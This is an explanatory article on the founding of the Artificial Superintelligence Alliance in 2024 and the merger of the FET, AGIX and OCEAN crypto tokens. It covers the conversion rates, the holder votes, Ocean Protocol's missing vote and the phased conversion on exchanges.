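# The founding of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and the 2024 merger of the FET, AGIX and OCEAN tokens

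## The three projects and their reasons for merging, up to March 2024

Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, three blockchain projects that work on artificial intelligence, announced a joint body called the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance on 27 March 2024. Their stated goal was to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, on open networks that no single company or government controls. They also proposed to merge their crypto tokens, FET, AGIX and OCEAN, into one, the ASI token, worth about $7.5 billion at that week's prices. The organisations behind the tokens would stay separate. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

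### What a token merger combines

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single operator can secretly change it. A crypto token is a unit recorded on such a ledger, which shows how many tokens each account, or wallet, holds. Holders can send their tokens to another wallet or sell them on an exchange. The program behind a token sets the rules for minting (creating new tokens) and burning (destroying existing ones).

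People used FET, AGIX and OCEAN to pay for services on the three networks, to vote on proposals, and to stake, which means locking tokens up as a deposit, usually in return for a reward. Many holders did none of these things and just hoped the price would rise. Traders often measure a token by its fully diluted value, which is the price of one token multiplied by the maximum supply, including tokens not yet in circulation. If a token trades at $2, with half a billion in circulation and a maximum of one billion, its fully diluted value is $2 billion, but the tokens in circulation are worth only $1 billion. The $7.5 billion figure for the merged token was its fully diluted value.

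Most tokens have an organisation behind them. *Three-Body Problem* (2024), the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis of the proposed merger, describes a common arrangement in which a for-profit company builds the software while a non-profit foundation receives a large share of the tokens and distributes them to develop the project. These foundations usually put major decisions to a vote. Some projects go further and set up a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which token holders are meant to run by voting. Mayer Brown cautioned that a handful of people often hold the passphrases to a DAO's main wallet and often have no legal duty to follow the votes.

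A token merger therefore changes much less than a merger of companies, which brings their staff, assets and debts under one management. Token holders swap an old token for a new one, and nothing else has to change. Jim Rutt, who hosted two of the founders on a podcast in autumn 2024, compared the deal to three companies combining their stocks into one but carrying on as three companies (The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260*). The comparison is good, except that a share usually gives its owner legal rights against the company, and a token usually does not.

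The founders deliberately chose to merge their tokens without combining their organisations. Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET and Trent McConaghy of Ocean Protocol told Rutt that each had considered merging with other crypto projects but held back because combining whole organisations looked too painful. Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai pushed to merge the tokens. The teams had talked for years about working together, but little had come of it because everyone was busy with their own products. Goertzel hoped that a common token would give them a reason to make the time. McConaghy saw cooperation as a bonus. Even without it, he expected the merger to bring a larger pool of buyers and sellers, a place among the top thirty tokens, and a better chance of inclusion in exchange-traded funds.

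### The three projects

Fetch.ai builds a network for software agents, programs that act somewhat independently for a user, for instance by finding and booking a service. Developers can run an agent on any machine and register it on the network, where users and other agents can find it. The company has its own blockchain for the network. FET is used to pay for transactions and agent services, and it also serves as a deposit that makes it expensive to flood the network with fake identities (Mafrur 2025, *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*). Fetch.ai's founder, Sheikh, was an early investor in DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought.

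SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services. Developers list a service in a registry on the blockchain, customers pay in AGIX, and a program holds the payment in escrow. The project also researches artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle unfamiliar problems about as well as a person can. Its main research system, OpenCog Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. Goertzel, who founded SingularityNET, helped popularise the term AGI and was chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, where he worked on the humanoid robot Sophia. He told Rutt that his platform and Fetch.ai's had quite similar aims. Both teams hoped that many simple agents working together would produce a higher intelligence, and he conceded that neither had yet shown this on any impressive scale.

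Ocean Protocol is a data exchange that Bruce Pon co-founded with McConaghy, who had earlier written AI software for designing computer chips. Data owners issue special tokens that buyers need to access a dataset. A more distinctive feature, "compute-to-data", sends the buyer's program to the data and returns only a result, so the raw records never leave their owner. McConaghy gave Rutt the example of a friend in cancer research who could not get more than a few thousand patient samples, far too few for the number of variables involved. People could use OCEAN to pay for data, vote, or stake on datasets they thought valuable.

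### The argument of 27 March 2024

Fetch.ai (2024) argued in *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* that large language models were improving so fast that AGI felt close, and that development might go straight past it to superintelligence. (In the autumn Goertzel and McConaghy both put AGI three to six years away, with superintelligence following within months or a few years.) Fetch.ai said the benefits would be so great that they "should not be controlled by the few and must therefore be decentralized." It also argued that competing with the large technology companies takes immense resources and control of every layer of the technology, from data to models to applications. Fetch.ai would contribute agents and a blockchain, SingularityNET its research, and Ocean Protocol its data exchange. The partners still lacked computing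 power, and planned to use the scale of the ASI token to secure chips and energy.

ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024) carries the joint press release, in which the founders explain what they wanted from the deal. Goertzel wanted a network with more power to take on "Big Tech". Sheikh stressed direct dealings between developers and users, without gatekeepers. Pon described the token as "the glue to orchestrate all actors with common incentives", a currency that machines could use to buy data and computation without a bank.

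One can agree that a few companies should not control superintelligence and still prefer regulation, public ownership or the free publication of models, none of which needs a token. Fetch.ai did not weigh these alternatives. The deal also did not match the argument for pooling resources, because the three projects were to keep their separate treasuries, teams and product plans.

### Why Goertzel would rather decentralise than slow down

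Goertzel had been making the political part of this case for some time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on technological risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Goertzel did not sign it and, according to Mindplex's *Should we pause development of AI systems smarter than GPT-4*, doubted that a six-month halt on larger language models would suddenly change what company leaders do. A month later, in *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) argued for truly opening up AI development instead.

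Goertzel sees risks in advanced AI. He told Rutt that the period between AGI and superintelligence held some unnerving uncertainties, and he favoured building a roughly human-like mind first because people have a better idea of how such a mind might come to care about them. But he sees concentrated control as the danger to act on. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, Shapira introduces him as an optimist who thinks AGI is more likely to benefit humanity if it is developed in the open than if a few corporations, governments or armies own it. Goertzel strongly disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

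The case for slowing down rests on a different fear, that nobody, however well-meaning, may be able to control the system. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, by Goertzel, responds to a later version of that case from the AI company Anthropic. By his summary, Anthropic feared that small faults in an AI's goals could compound as models build their successors, and it wanted to keep open the option of slowing or pausing. Goertzel called this shallow reasoning and argued for decentralised networks instead. The disagreement is about which failure is more likely. Spreading the system over many owners helps if the main risk is a powerful owner with bad aims, but makes things worse if the main risk is the system itself, because no one could then switch it off. Goertzel himself pointed out to Rutt that no single company would be responsible for an AGI running as open-source code on machines in many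 countries, and he presented this as an advantage.

### Can a token supply computing power or spread control?

The $7.5 billion was the token's price multiplied by its supply, not money anyone could spend on chips. The partners planned to mint new tokens for the merger, but these would go to AGIX and OCEAN holders in exchange for their existing tokens, so the merger itself raised no money.

A token can still help to buy computing power in two ways. A foundation can sell tokens from its treasury to buy machines, which is easier when the token has many buyers. Or a network can pay tokens to people who contribute machines. By autumn 2024 Fetch.ai and SingularityNET were each doing something like the first, buying servers to host agents and models. Goertzel admitted to Rutt that this was centralised in a way. The original plan had been for developers to host their own AI, but most of them didn't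 know how or didn't want to. He added that nobody had to use the new server farms and that anyone could set up a rival.

McConaghy acknowledged that the Alliance was weak at the computing layer and looked to new members to strengthen it. The main one was CUDOS, a cloud-computing provider. The Defiant's *AI-Focused ASI Alliance Aims To Onboard Cudos As Fourth Member* reported a plan in September 2024 for CUDOS holders to swap their tokens for FET, whose supply would grow by about 3 per cent. The Alliance used the shared token as currency to acquire a supplier. Mafrur's review gives little reason to think this supplier could make any difference in a race against companies with vast clusters of specialised chips. He judged the computing capacity of decentralised networks to be far below that of the big firms, with extra delays from coordinating scattered machines.

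Mafrur's more serious objection concerns control. Blockchains are too slow and costly to run serious AI models, so the AI runs elsewhere. SingularityNET's services run on ordinary external servers, Fetch.ai's agents run off the blockchain, and Ocean Protocol stores the data itself off it too. The blockchain handles listings, access rights and payment. A customer can verify that the payment went through, but has no robust way to verify that the server ran the promised model or ran it properly. Checking would often mean repeating the whole computation, which defeats the purpose of paying someone else to do it. Mafrur concluded that such projects often copy the structure of a centralised AI service and add token payments and voting, and that some risk serving mainly as objects of speculation. He cites earlier research that found AI-themed tokens beat their expected returns by up to 41 per cent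 within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, although the release had not improved their networks.

Mafrur worked mostly from the projects' designs and other papers. He calls usage modest without giving figures for the three networks, but the founders did not really dispute this. Goertzel told Rutt that crypto networks in general saw little use outside finance. A few music and sound applications on SingularityNET had hundreds of thousands of users, but none was a leader in its field. McConaghy was more upbeat. He put the volume on Ocean Protocol's prediction service at about $100 million a month, but that service mostly forecast short-term cryptocurrency prices.

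The founders answer with two arguments about the future. McConaghy's is about incentives. Bitcoin began as a piece of software on an internet forum, and by paying people to run it, it grew into what he considers the most powerful computer in the world. Tokens might do the same for AI. This is the founders' best argument, but Mafrur's point about checking is a serious objection to it. Bitcoin can pay strangers safely because anyone can confirm their work instantly, whereas people can rarely check an AI model's answer that way. Goertzel's argument is simpler. If a better AI is built and put on a decentralised network, people will use it because it is better. That may be so, but the research has to succeed first, and the token contributes only by funding it.

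Goertzel has since offered a technical reply as well. In DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, he described a planned blockchain called ASI:Chain. Its programming language should let people prove what a program will do before they deploy it, and time locks and elected validators would guard against malicious changes. If the chain works, it would answer part of Mafrur's complaint, though proving properties of code in advance is still some way from proving that a remote server ran a large neural network honestly.

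A token might also spread control through voting. The ASI Alliance's *Governance* page describes token-weighted votes, so someone with a thousand times as many tokens as another holder has a thousand times the voting power. This spreads control more widely than having a single chief executive, but much less evenly than giving each person one vote.

### Who would decide

According to Mayer Brown, the Alliance's founding document, the Vision Paper, defines superintelligence as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and provides for a new joint foundation in Singapore. A governing council would guide it, with Sheikh as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Pon and McConaghy as the members from Ocean Protocol. On 15 May 2024 the partners had not yet incorporated the foundation, which *Technical Report #4.1* (2024) places "most likely in Singapore", and legal and governance work was waiting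 on it. The ASI Alliance's index of documents later lists a statement from the board of directors of a company called Superintelligence Alliance LTD.

Admitting new projects, expanding the supply of the ASI token, and changing the council's constitution each required the approval of two thirds of the council and a majority vote of token holders. The council could choose to use the same procedure for other important matters. It had four members with one vote each, so two thirds meant three votes, and Sheikh and Goertzel could not pass a decision without at least one of the two members from Ocean Protocol. Even then, no decision was binding until all three foundations had ratified it separately, which gave each of them a veto.

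Mayer Brown pointed out that a foundation that consults its community does so through its token, and the merger would eliminate AGIX and OCEAN. The firm could not tell how SingularityNET or Ocean Protocol would then identify their voters.

Mayer Brown's lawyers saw a joint venture as the closest familiar structure to the Alliance. In a joint venture, existing businesses set up a separate entity for a shared project and keep their other affairs apart. The Alliance similarly had a new body, a board-like group drawn from its members, and partners that would survive if the venture failed. The firm contrasted it with the largest earlier combination of two crypto projects, Rari Capital and Fei Protocol, and thought it might be the largest decentralised joint venture so far.

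Token holders lacked protections that shareholders have in an ordinary company. Company directors have fiduciary duties, a legal obligation to put the interests of those they serve ahead of their own. The council members and the foundations owed token holders no such duty, and the council members kept their jobs at the separate projects, whose interests could diverge. Token holders also could not count on the usual rights to see records. They were to give up AGIX and OCEAN, which Mayer Brown expected to be worthless until converted, and American holders would probably owe tax on the exchange.

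The partners were not obliged to work together, either. Mayer Brown wrote that holders who approved the plan could be sure of a merged token, but had no assurance that the three projects would ever build anything together. Fetch.ai had presented this independence as an advantage, saying that each foundation could do as it liked, "without coercion or compulsion", and that two teams could even work on the same problem separately. Community members were free to leave at any time. The announcement contained no terms for a foundation that left after its holders had converted their tokens.

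## The conversion rates and the votes, March and April 2024

Under the merger terms, one FET would become one ASI token, one AGIX would become 0.433350 ASI tokens, and one OCEAN would become 0.433226. Fetch.ai promised that these rates would never change. It also promised that all three communities of token holders would get proposals to vote on, but only two of them did.

### From one day's prices to the rates

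The partners took a snapshot of the three tokens on Monday 25 March 2024, two days before they announced the merger. They wanted AGIX and OCEAN holders to receive new tokens in proportion to what their old ones were worth. For AGIX, this means dividing its fully diluted value by the price of one FET, which gives the number of new tokens due to all AGIX holders together. Dividing again by the maximum supply of AGIX gives the amount due for each one. The supply enters both steps and cancels out, which leaves a simple ratio:

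conversion rate = price of one AGIX ÷ price of one FET

On the day of the snapshot, an AGIX was worth a little over 43 per cent of a FET. OCEAN traded within 0.03 per cent of the price of AGIX, so their conversion rates match to three decimal places.

*Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* gives only rates and totals, so the dollar prices behind these ratios cannot be worked out from it. CoinDesk's *Three Decentralized Platforms to Merge AI Tokens, Create AI Alliance* (2024) reported a starting price of $2.82 for the ASI token. If FET was priced at $2.82 in the snapshot, AGIX and OCEAN were each priced at about $1.22.

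The maximum supplies did not affect the rates, but they determined how many tokens Fetch.ai would have to mint. Fetch.ai put the number at 867 million for AGIX holders and 611 million for OCEAN holders, about 1.48 billion in all. The sum works out as follows, with the dollar values taken at the starting price:

| Old token | Maximum supply | Rate | ASI tokens | Share of the total | Value at $2.82 |
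|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FET | about 1.15 billion | 1 | 1.15 billion | 44% | $3.3 billion |
| AGIX | about 2.0 billion | 0.433350 | 867 million | 33% | $2.4 billion |
| OCEAN | about 1.41 billion | 0.433226 | 611 million | 23% | $1.7 billion |
| Total | | | 2.63 billion | 100% | $7.4 billion |

The total is slightly below the announced $7.5 billion, a figure that implies a price of $2.85 a token. The joint press release carried by ITWeb Africa used prices from 26 March and gave a total of $7.6 billion, or $2.89 a token. The differences are consistent with prices taken at different times.

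The maximum supply of AGIX also included tokens that did not exist yet. CoinMarketCap's *SingularityNET price*, whose figures date from well after the merger, lists a maximum supply of 2 billion AGIX and a total supply of 1.37 billion. If the gap was similar in March 2024, about 270 million of the new tokens were for AGIX that nobody owned.

Someone with 1,000 AGIX would receive 433.35 ASI tokens, worth $1,222 at the starting price, and someone with 1,000 OCEAN would receive 433.226, worth about 35 cents less. Neither would gain or lose anything on paper at the snapshot prices. The AGIX holder's share would go from one two-millionth of the AGIX supply to roughly one six-millionth of the merged token's supply, which was worth three times as much in total.

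### Why FET was the base token

Fetch.ai called FET the "reserve" and "benchmark" currency of the Alliance without explaining why the partners had chosen it. One possible reason is that FET had the highest fully diluted value of the three, so keeping it left the largest block of holders with the same number of tokens. OCEAN would have been an awkward choice because its foundation could no longer mint any. According to Ocean Protocol's *The Ocean Token*, the foundation gave up all control over the token's contract in mid-2023. Fetch.ai also had its own blockchain, which could host the merged token.

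The choice meant that AGIX and OCEAN holders depended on Fetch.ai's side to create their new tokens. For FET holders, it more than doubled the planned supply of their token. FXStreet's *FET, AGIX, OCEAN prices drop as ASI governance votes start* (2024) quoted a FET holder who promised to vote yes only if the maximum supply was 1.5 billion, and who expected many others to vote no as well.

This objection is mostly mistaken. With the FET supply at 1.15 billion, a cap of 1.5 billion would have left about 350 million tokens for AGIX and OCEAN holders, less than a quarter of what the snapshot prices entitled them to, so they would have had no reason to accept. The partners could have reached 1.5 billion fairly by reducing everyone's holdings proportionally, but that would not have changed anyone's share. FET holders had better reason to worry about unissued AGIX, since issuing it would dilute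 everyone in the merged token, not just AGIX holders.

### What a fixed rate does

A fixed conversion rate links the tokens' prices even before anyone can convert. If FET trades at $3.00 and AGIX at $1.20, a trader can buy 1,000 AGIX for $1,200 and later exchange them for 433.35 ASI tokens, which should be worth about $1,300. Traders will buy AGIX and sell FET until the gap closes. Fetch.ai expected "smart arbitrageurs" to keep the prices in line through such trades.

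The tokens' prices matched the conversion rates only roughly. When Fetch.ai's first vote opened, FXStreet reported that FET, AGIX and OCEAN had fallen by 6, 8 and 7 per cent, and thought arbitrage was the likely reason they were moving together. But the whole crypto market was falling, so all three might well have dropped anyway. Cryptonary's *Inside the mega-merger shaking up the decentralised AI landscape* (2024) provides stronger evidence. It calculated on 4 April that a holder of 100 FET who first swapped them for AGIX would end up with about 107 ASI tokens instead of 100, a gain of almost $20. AGIX was therefore trading 6 or 7 per cent below its conversion value.

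A gap of that size is not very surprising. The votes were still under way, the partners had not set a date for conversion, and a trader who bought AGIX for the discount would be stuck with it if the merger failed. Cryptonary suggested the swap to people who held a lot of FET on an exchange, but warned that transaction fees could make it pointless for those who held FET in their own wallets.

The planned conversion also ran in only one direction. Once it opened, it would stop AGIX and OCEAN from trading far below the fixed rate, because anyone could buy the cheap tokens and convert them. The two tokens could still trade above that rate, since nobody could convert ASI tokens back into AGIX or OCEAN.

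Fixing the rate also fixed the tokens' relative values as they stood on a single day. If AGIX had been 10 per cent higher against FET that Monday, its holders would have received about 87 million more tokens, worth some $240 million. An average over several weeks would have reduced the effect of chance, and Fetch.ai gave no reason for using one day. After the snapshot, success at any one project would benefit all holders alike. That was partly the purpose of a common token, but it was a poor deal for anyone who had bought OCEAN because they expected Ocean Protocol to do better than the other two.

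### The promise of no deadline

Fetch.ai wrote that there was no deadline and that holders could convert as soon as the tool was ready "or 10 years from now if they want to." Its guide for holders, *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Merge $ASI* (2024), explained that some people had locked up their AGIX or OCEAN for long periods, and that an indefinite offer at a fixed rate let them wait for their tokens to unlock without exchange-rate risk.

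Holders who waited would still be able to convert their tokens but would find it harder to do anything else with them. Fetch.ai expected exchanges to convert their customers' AGIX and OCEAN automatically and then retire the old tickers. It could not guarantee that anyone who sent old tokens to an exchange after that would get them back or have them converted. The Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET foundations also planned to withdraw the funds they had supplied for trading the old tokens on decentralised exchanges, once holders had converted 95 per cent of the supply.

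Fetch.ai did not say who would keep new tokens available for the promised decade, or what would happen to the offer if one of the three projects left. By the time conversion began that summer, Fetch.ai had weakened the wording, writing in *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Unveil Token with Migration dApp Tools Now Live* that the contracts for converting tokens would be "open for years".

### Fetch.ai's three votes

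Fetch.ai split the decision into three proposals. ASI-01 covered the renaming of FET and its network, new versions of the FET contracts on two other blockchains, and notice that the supply would change so that other projects could join. ASI-02 proposed adding AGIX and ASI-03 proposed adding OCEAN, so FET holders could have accepted one partner and rejected the other.

Only people who had staked FET could vote, and each vote counted in proportion to the amount staked. They could choose yes, no, "no with veto" or abstain. On Fetch.ai's network, holders stake through a validator, an operator who helps run the blockchain. If a holder did not vote, the validator's vote counted for that holder's stake. Those who had staked through an exchange had to ask the exchange whether they could vote.

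Valopers, a website that tracks votes on the network, recorded the results in Valopers' *ASI-01* (2024), Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) and Valopers' *ASI-03* (2024):

| Proposal | Dates | Turnout (quorum 40%) | Yes | FET voting yes | FET voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-01, FET becomes ASI | 2–7 April | 44.81% | 99.81% | 247,049,552 | 455,831 |
| ASI-02, AGIX joins | 8–13 April | 43.79% | 99.55% | 240,798,390 | 1,076,131 |
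| ASI-03, OCEAN joins | 8–13 April | 43.74% | 99.75% | 240,991,582 | 586,865 |

These results are good evidence that no large, organised group of stakers opposed the merger. The supporters also had money at stake, since 247 million FET was worth about $700 million at the starting price. According to CoinGape's *Fetch AI, AGIX and OCEAN Merger Bags 99% FET Community Support*, Fetch.ai called ASI-01 the largest vote on its network by participation.

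The yes votes on each proposal represented only about 21 per cent of all FET, so the tallies do not show that most FET holders wanted the merger, let alone nearly all. Judging by the tallies, turnout was measured as a share of about 552 million FET, presumably the amount staked at the time, which is less than half of the maximum supply. The tallies also count tokens rather than people, so a few large holders could account for much of the total. An unknown part of it came from stakers who did not vote and whose validator voted for them.

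The proposals came closer to failing on turnout than on opposition. ASI-03 would have missed the quorum if holders of about 21 million of the FET that voted on it had not voted. Outvoting its supporters would have taken about 240 million FET. Because votes against a proposal also counted towards the quorum, a staker who disliked the merger had a reason not to vote, and could also sell. The tiny share of no votes therefore probably understates the opposition, though it is hard to tell by how much.

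Holders also had little time to consider the rates. The Block's *Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol tokens surge amid proposed merger plans* reported that the projects would hold a 14-day consultation and then vote between 2 and 16 April. But the first vote opened six days after the announcement, so any consultation of that length must have overlapped with the voting. Stakers could accept or reject the rates from the snapshot, but could not propose different ones.

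### SingularityNET's vote

SingularityNET opened its vote on 4 April, according to a post quoted in CryptoRank's *AI Coins* (2024). AGIX existed on two blockchains, Ethereum and Cardano, and holders on either could vote. ASI Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?* gives the rule as "one token one vote", with equal weight for both versions. Coinlive gave the closing time as noon UTC on 16 April.

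Mayer Brown reported that the merger needed a supermajority of AGIX holders but did not give the threshold. The holders approved the merger, and CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reported the support of "a significant majority" but gave no tally or turnout figure. The strength of support is therefore much harder to judge than at Fetch.ai.

The supply arithmetic includes unissued AGIX, which raises the question of whether this ballot also authorised new tokens. CoinGape describes a vote on the merger alone and does not mention minting AGIX. SingularityNET had already asked its holders about new tokens, but that vote concerned a move to Cardano, not the merger. In AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano*, Goertzel reported that over 90 per cent of the vote had gone to the plan, which included issuing a new version of the token on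 Cardano.

### The vote that Ocean Protocol did not hold

On 27 March Fetch.ai wrote that "all three companies will field governance proposals to their respective communities". According to the joint press release, the merger depended on majority approval from those communities. But Ocean Protocol never held a vote of OCEAN holders. Mayer Brown said so on 18 April, and put "approve" in quotation marks when describing how Ocean Protocol had agreed to join.

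The Alliance's own material also indicates that only FET and AGIX holders voted. The FAQ in its documentation includes "How do I vote on the proposal?" for AGIX and FET holders, but not for OCEAN holders. When Fetch.ai announced the result on 16 April in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), it named only its own community and SingularityNET's as having voted. Bruce Pon of Ocean Protocol was glad that "the Fetch and SingularityNET communities have cleared this hurdle". But the same notice refers to "majority approval from each community", and some of the press took this to include Ocean Protocol's. CoinMarketCap's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI) Emerges* reported that token holders of all three projects had given their approval. FXStreet's *Fetch.AI, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol $7.5 billion merger into ASI token approved* correctly named only two projects whose holders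 had done so.

According to a post for OCEAN holders on the website of the crypto exchange Binance, no vote was necessary because Ocean had given up all control over minting OCEAN. The post seems to repeat an announcement from elsewhere and is not an official statement from Ocean Protocol, but the foundation had in fact renounced the contract the year before.

This justification explains why holders had no technical step to authorise, since Ocean Protocol did not need to change its own token. It does not explain why the foundation could commit to the merger without asking them, particularly after Fetch.ai had promised that it would ask.

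A better argument for skipping the vote is that OCEAN holders could refuse individually by not converting. FET holders could refuse only by voting, because the merger would dilute all of them, including those who objected. In practice, though, refusing was difficult for OCEAN holders, because exchanges were going to convert their customers' tokens by default and anyone who kept OCEAN risked holding a worthless token. SingularityNET gave AGIX holders a vote even though they were in much the same position.

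A vote might not have revealed much about ordinary OCEAN holders. *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, an open note by the ASI Alliance, Ocean's opponent in the later dispute, cites a technical note that Ocean published in May 2023. Before renouncing the contract, Ocean had minted 719.1 million OCEAN, 51 per cent of the supply, to a multisig, a wallet that several keyholders control together. The tokens were meant for community incentives. In April 2024 the Alliance's Vision Paper still counted around 700 million in such wallets and in contracts that release tokens over time. Under SingularityNET's rule of one token one vote, a few keyholders could have decided the result unless the organisers had excluded those tokens. But a vote would have given Ocean Protocol a recorded mandate, and the lack of one became an argument against it after it left the Alliance.

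## Carrying out the merger and the ASI ticker, from May 2024

After the votes in April 2024, Fetch.ai wrote in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* that it expected the merger to start "in the coming weeks". The exchange of tokens began on 1 July, after a postponement and a change of plan. Under the new plan, AGIX and OCEAN would first become FET, and FET would later become the ASI token. As of December 2026, the second step has not happened, and the merged token still trades under FET's ticker, the short code that exchanges use to list a token.

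### The moving launch date

On 29 May, in *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Finalize June 13 Merger* (2024), Fetch.ai said that FET would be renamed ASI on 11 June and that the merger would be "fully completed" on 13 June. FET holders could start swapping their tokens for ASI tokens on 11 June, and AGIX and OCEAN holders could do so from 13 June. According to Fetch.ai, the three tokens had more than 200,000 holders in total.

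On 11 June, the day the merger was due to begin, the three projects postponed it until 15 July. In *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Announces Revised Timeline for Token Merger* (2024), they blamed the "logistical requirements and technical dependencies" of exchanges, validators and other partners. Sheikh said the teams were still settling the last steps with centralised exchanges, which hold tokens for their customers. The Alliance did not name any exchange or mention regulation. It also promised to share the token contracts, the migration contracts and their audits later that week, so it had apparently not published the code by the day holders were supposed to start using it, and may itself have needed more time.

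The Alliance said it expected no further delays. Three days later Binance, the largest exchange by trading volume, announced a different timetable. According to Coin Edition's *Binance to List New ASI Token After FET, OCEAN, and AGIX Merger* (2024), Binance would suspend deposits and withdrawals of all three tokens on 1 July and start trading the ASI token on 5 July, ten days before the Alliance's date.

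On 20 June the Alliance announced in *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Update on ASI Token Merger* (2024) that it would split the merger into two phases. Phase 1 would start on 1 July and "temporarily" convert AGIX and OCEAN into FET. Phase 2 would convert FET, and any remaining AGIX or OCEAN, into the ASI token. The Alliance gave no date for Phase 2. On 25 June, Fetch.ai's guide for holders, *Navigating the ASI Token Merger* (2024), scheduled Phase 2 for mid-July, but on 1 July Fetch.ai left the timing open again.

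The Alliance called this the smoothest possible transition but did not explain why it had abandoned a single-step merger. The most likely reason is that two phases meant much less work for the exchanges. Under the earlier plan, each exchange would have had to close its FET market and open a new one under another ticker. Now it could keep its FET market, close those for AGIX and OCEAN, and credit customers with FET. Traders did not seem to mind the change. When BeInCrypto's *Binance to Delist OCEAN and AGIX in Support for Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* reported Binance's revised plan, all three tokens had gained more than 30 per cent in a day, though other AI tokens were also rising.

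### Converting from a private wallet

In Phase 1, holders exchanged AGIX or OCEAN for FET at the fixed rates through migration contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On the website of SingularityDAO, a crypto-finance platform, they connected a wallet and confirmed two transactions, one giving the contract permission to take the old tokens and one making the exchange. The only charge was the usual Ethereum transaction fee. Some wallets did not show the new balance until the owner added FET to the list of tokens.

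The contracts probably paid out FET that the Alliance had deposited in advance, since it planned to retire the contracts in Phase 2 once they were "depleted". The Alliance's *How does this benefit token holders?* promised that the exchange would burn the old AGIX and OCEAN tokens, which would otherwise have continued to exist alongside the FET that replaced them.

Holders with private wallets did not have to do anything unless they had lent tokens to trading pools on decentralised exchanges, in which case they had to withdraw the tokens and move them to new pools themselves. FET holders had nothing to convert yet, and Fetch.ai told everyone else that there was no urgency.

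Phase 1 worked only on Ethereum. Holders of AGIX on Cardano could send their tokens across a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, and then convert them, or they could wait for a way to convert them on Cardano. On 6 September the ASI Alliance issued a version of FET on Cardano to replace AGIX there, with a direct conversion tool to follow that month. It also updated SingularityNET's existing bridge to carry FET between the two blockchains. The Alliance could have called the new Cardano token ASI from the start, but it chose FET and spoke of an "eventual ticker change".

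### Converting on an exchange

Fetch.ai still expected exchanges to convert their customers' tokens automatically, but it could not guarantee that every exchange would take part.

Binance planned to end trading in AGIX and OCEAN on 1 July. *Binance Completes Merge of Fetch.ai (FET), Ocean Protocol (OCEAN), and SingularityNET (AGIX)* (Ding, 2024) reported that by 5 July the exchange had finished the conversion and reopened deposits and withdrawals of FET. Binance no longer let customers withdraw AGIX or OCEAN, but it offered a function for swapping the old tokens, presumably for balances that the main conversion had missed.

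The exchange OKX scheduled its AGIX conversion for 1 July, according to FinTech Futures' *OKX Announces Support for AGIX Token Migration*. It would cancel open orders and stop trading at 8:00 UTC, stop deposits and withdrawals at 10:00, and record customers' balances at 16:00 to calculate how much FET each should get. AGIX in transit to or from OKX at that time would not count. Matrixport, a crypto financial-services company, also converted its customers' tokens and told them that news of FET's renaming to ASI would follow "shortly".

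BCM, a smaller trading platform, did not convert its customers' tokens. It said its liquidity providers for these tokens had decided not to support the merger, and it directed customers to the Alliance's website for instructions.

The Block later described the conversion as voluntary, which is accurate for people with private wallets. But Binance and OKX converted their customers' AGIX to FET unless the customers withdrew it in time, so the amount exchanges converted is poor evidence of how many holders wanted the merger.

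### What "complete" meant

The ASI Alliance declared Phase 1 complete in the summer of 2024. Its press release is undated but refers to the Cardano tools as still to come, so it must date from between 1 July and the launch of FET on Cardano on 6 September. By the time of the release, "over 50% of the circulating Alliance token supply" had merged, including the foundations' treasuries and the balances on supporting exchanges.

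The Alliance did not say whether this supply included FET. FET accounted for about 44 per cent of the merged token's planned supply before any conversions. If the Alliance counted it as already merged, and if the circulating supplies were in similar proportion, then converting only about a ninth of the AGIX and OCEAN would have been enough to pass 50 per cent. If it counted only AGIX and OCEAN, more than half of those had converted. Either way, the total included large blocks that foundations and exchanges had moved, so it is weak evidence of what individual holders chose to do.

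The Alliance had completed only the bulk conversion on Ethereum. Holders on Cardano and BNB Chain, another blockchain, were still waiting for tools, and many private wallets still held AGIX or OCEAN. The ASI token did not exist.

Some figures overstate the fall in the tokens' value during the merger. In September The Defiant reported that their combined market value had fallen by 27.7 per cent since 1 July, from $4.58 billion to $3.31 billion, although the price of FET had fallen by only 3.6 per cent, from $1.38 to $1.33. The starting figure adds $3.44 billion for FET to $761 million for AGIX and $379 million for OCEAN. But $3.44 billion at $1.38 a token implies about 2.5 billion FET, more than twice FET's old maximum supply. That number must already include the FET set aside for AGIX and OCEAN holders, so adding the value of AGIX and OCEAN counted their holdings twice.

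### The admission of CUDOS

On 11 September 2024 the Alliance proposed to admit CUDOS, the cloud-computing provider, again by a vote and a fixed conversion rate. The terms were tougher than the founders'. Its *ASI Governance Proposal* (2024) set a basic rate of 112.427 CUDOS for one FET, and a 5 per cent fee raised it to 118.344. Someone with 100,000 CUDOS would get about 845 FET instead of 889. The fee was to pay for marketing, research, development, integration and legal work. Ordinary holders would receive their FET over three months, and the CUDOS treasury over ten.

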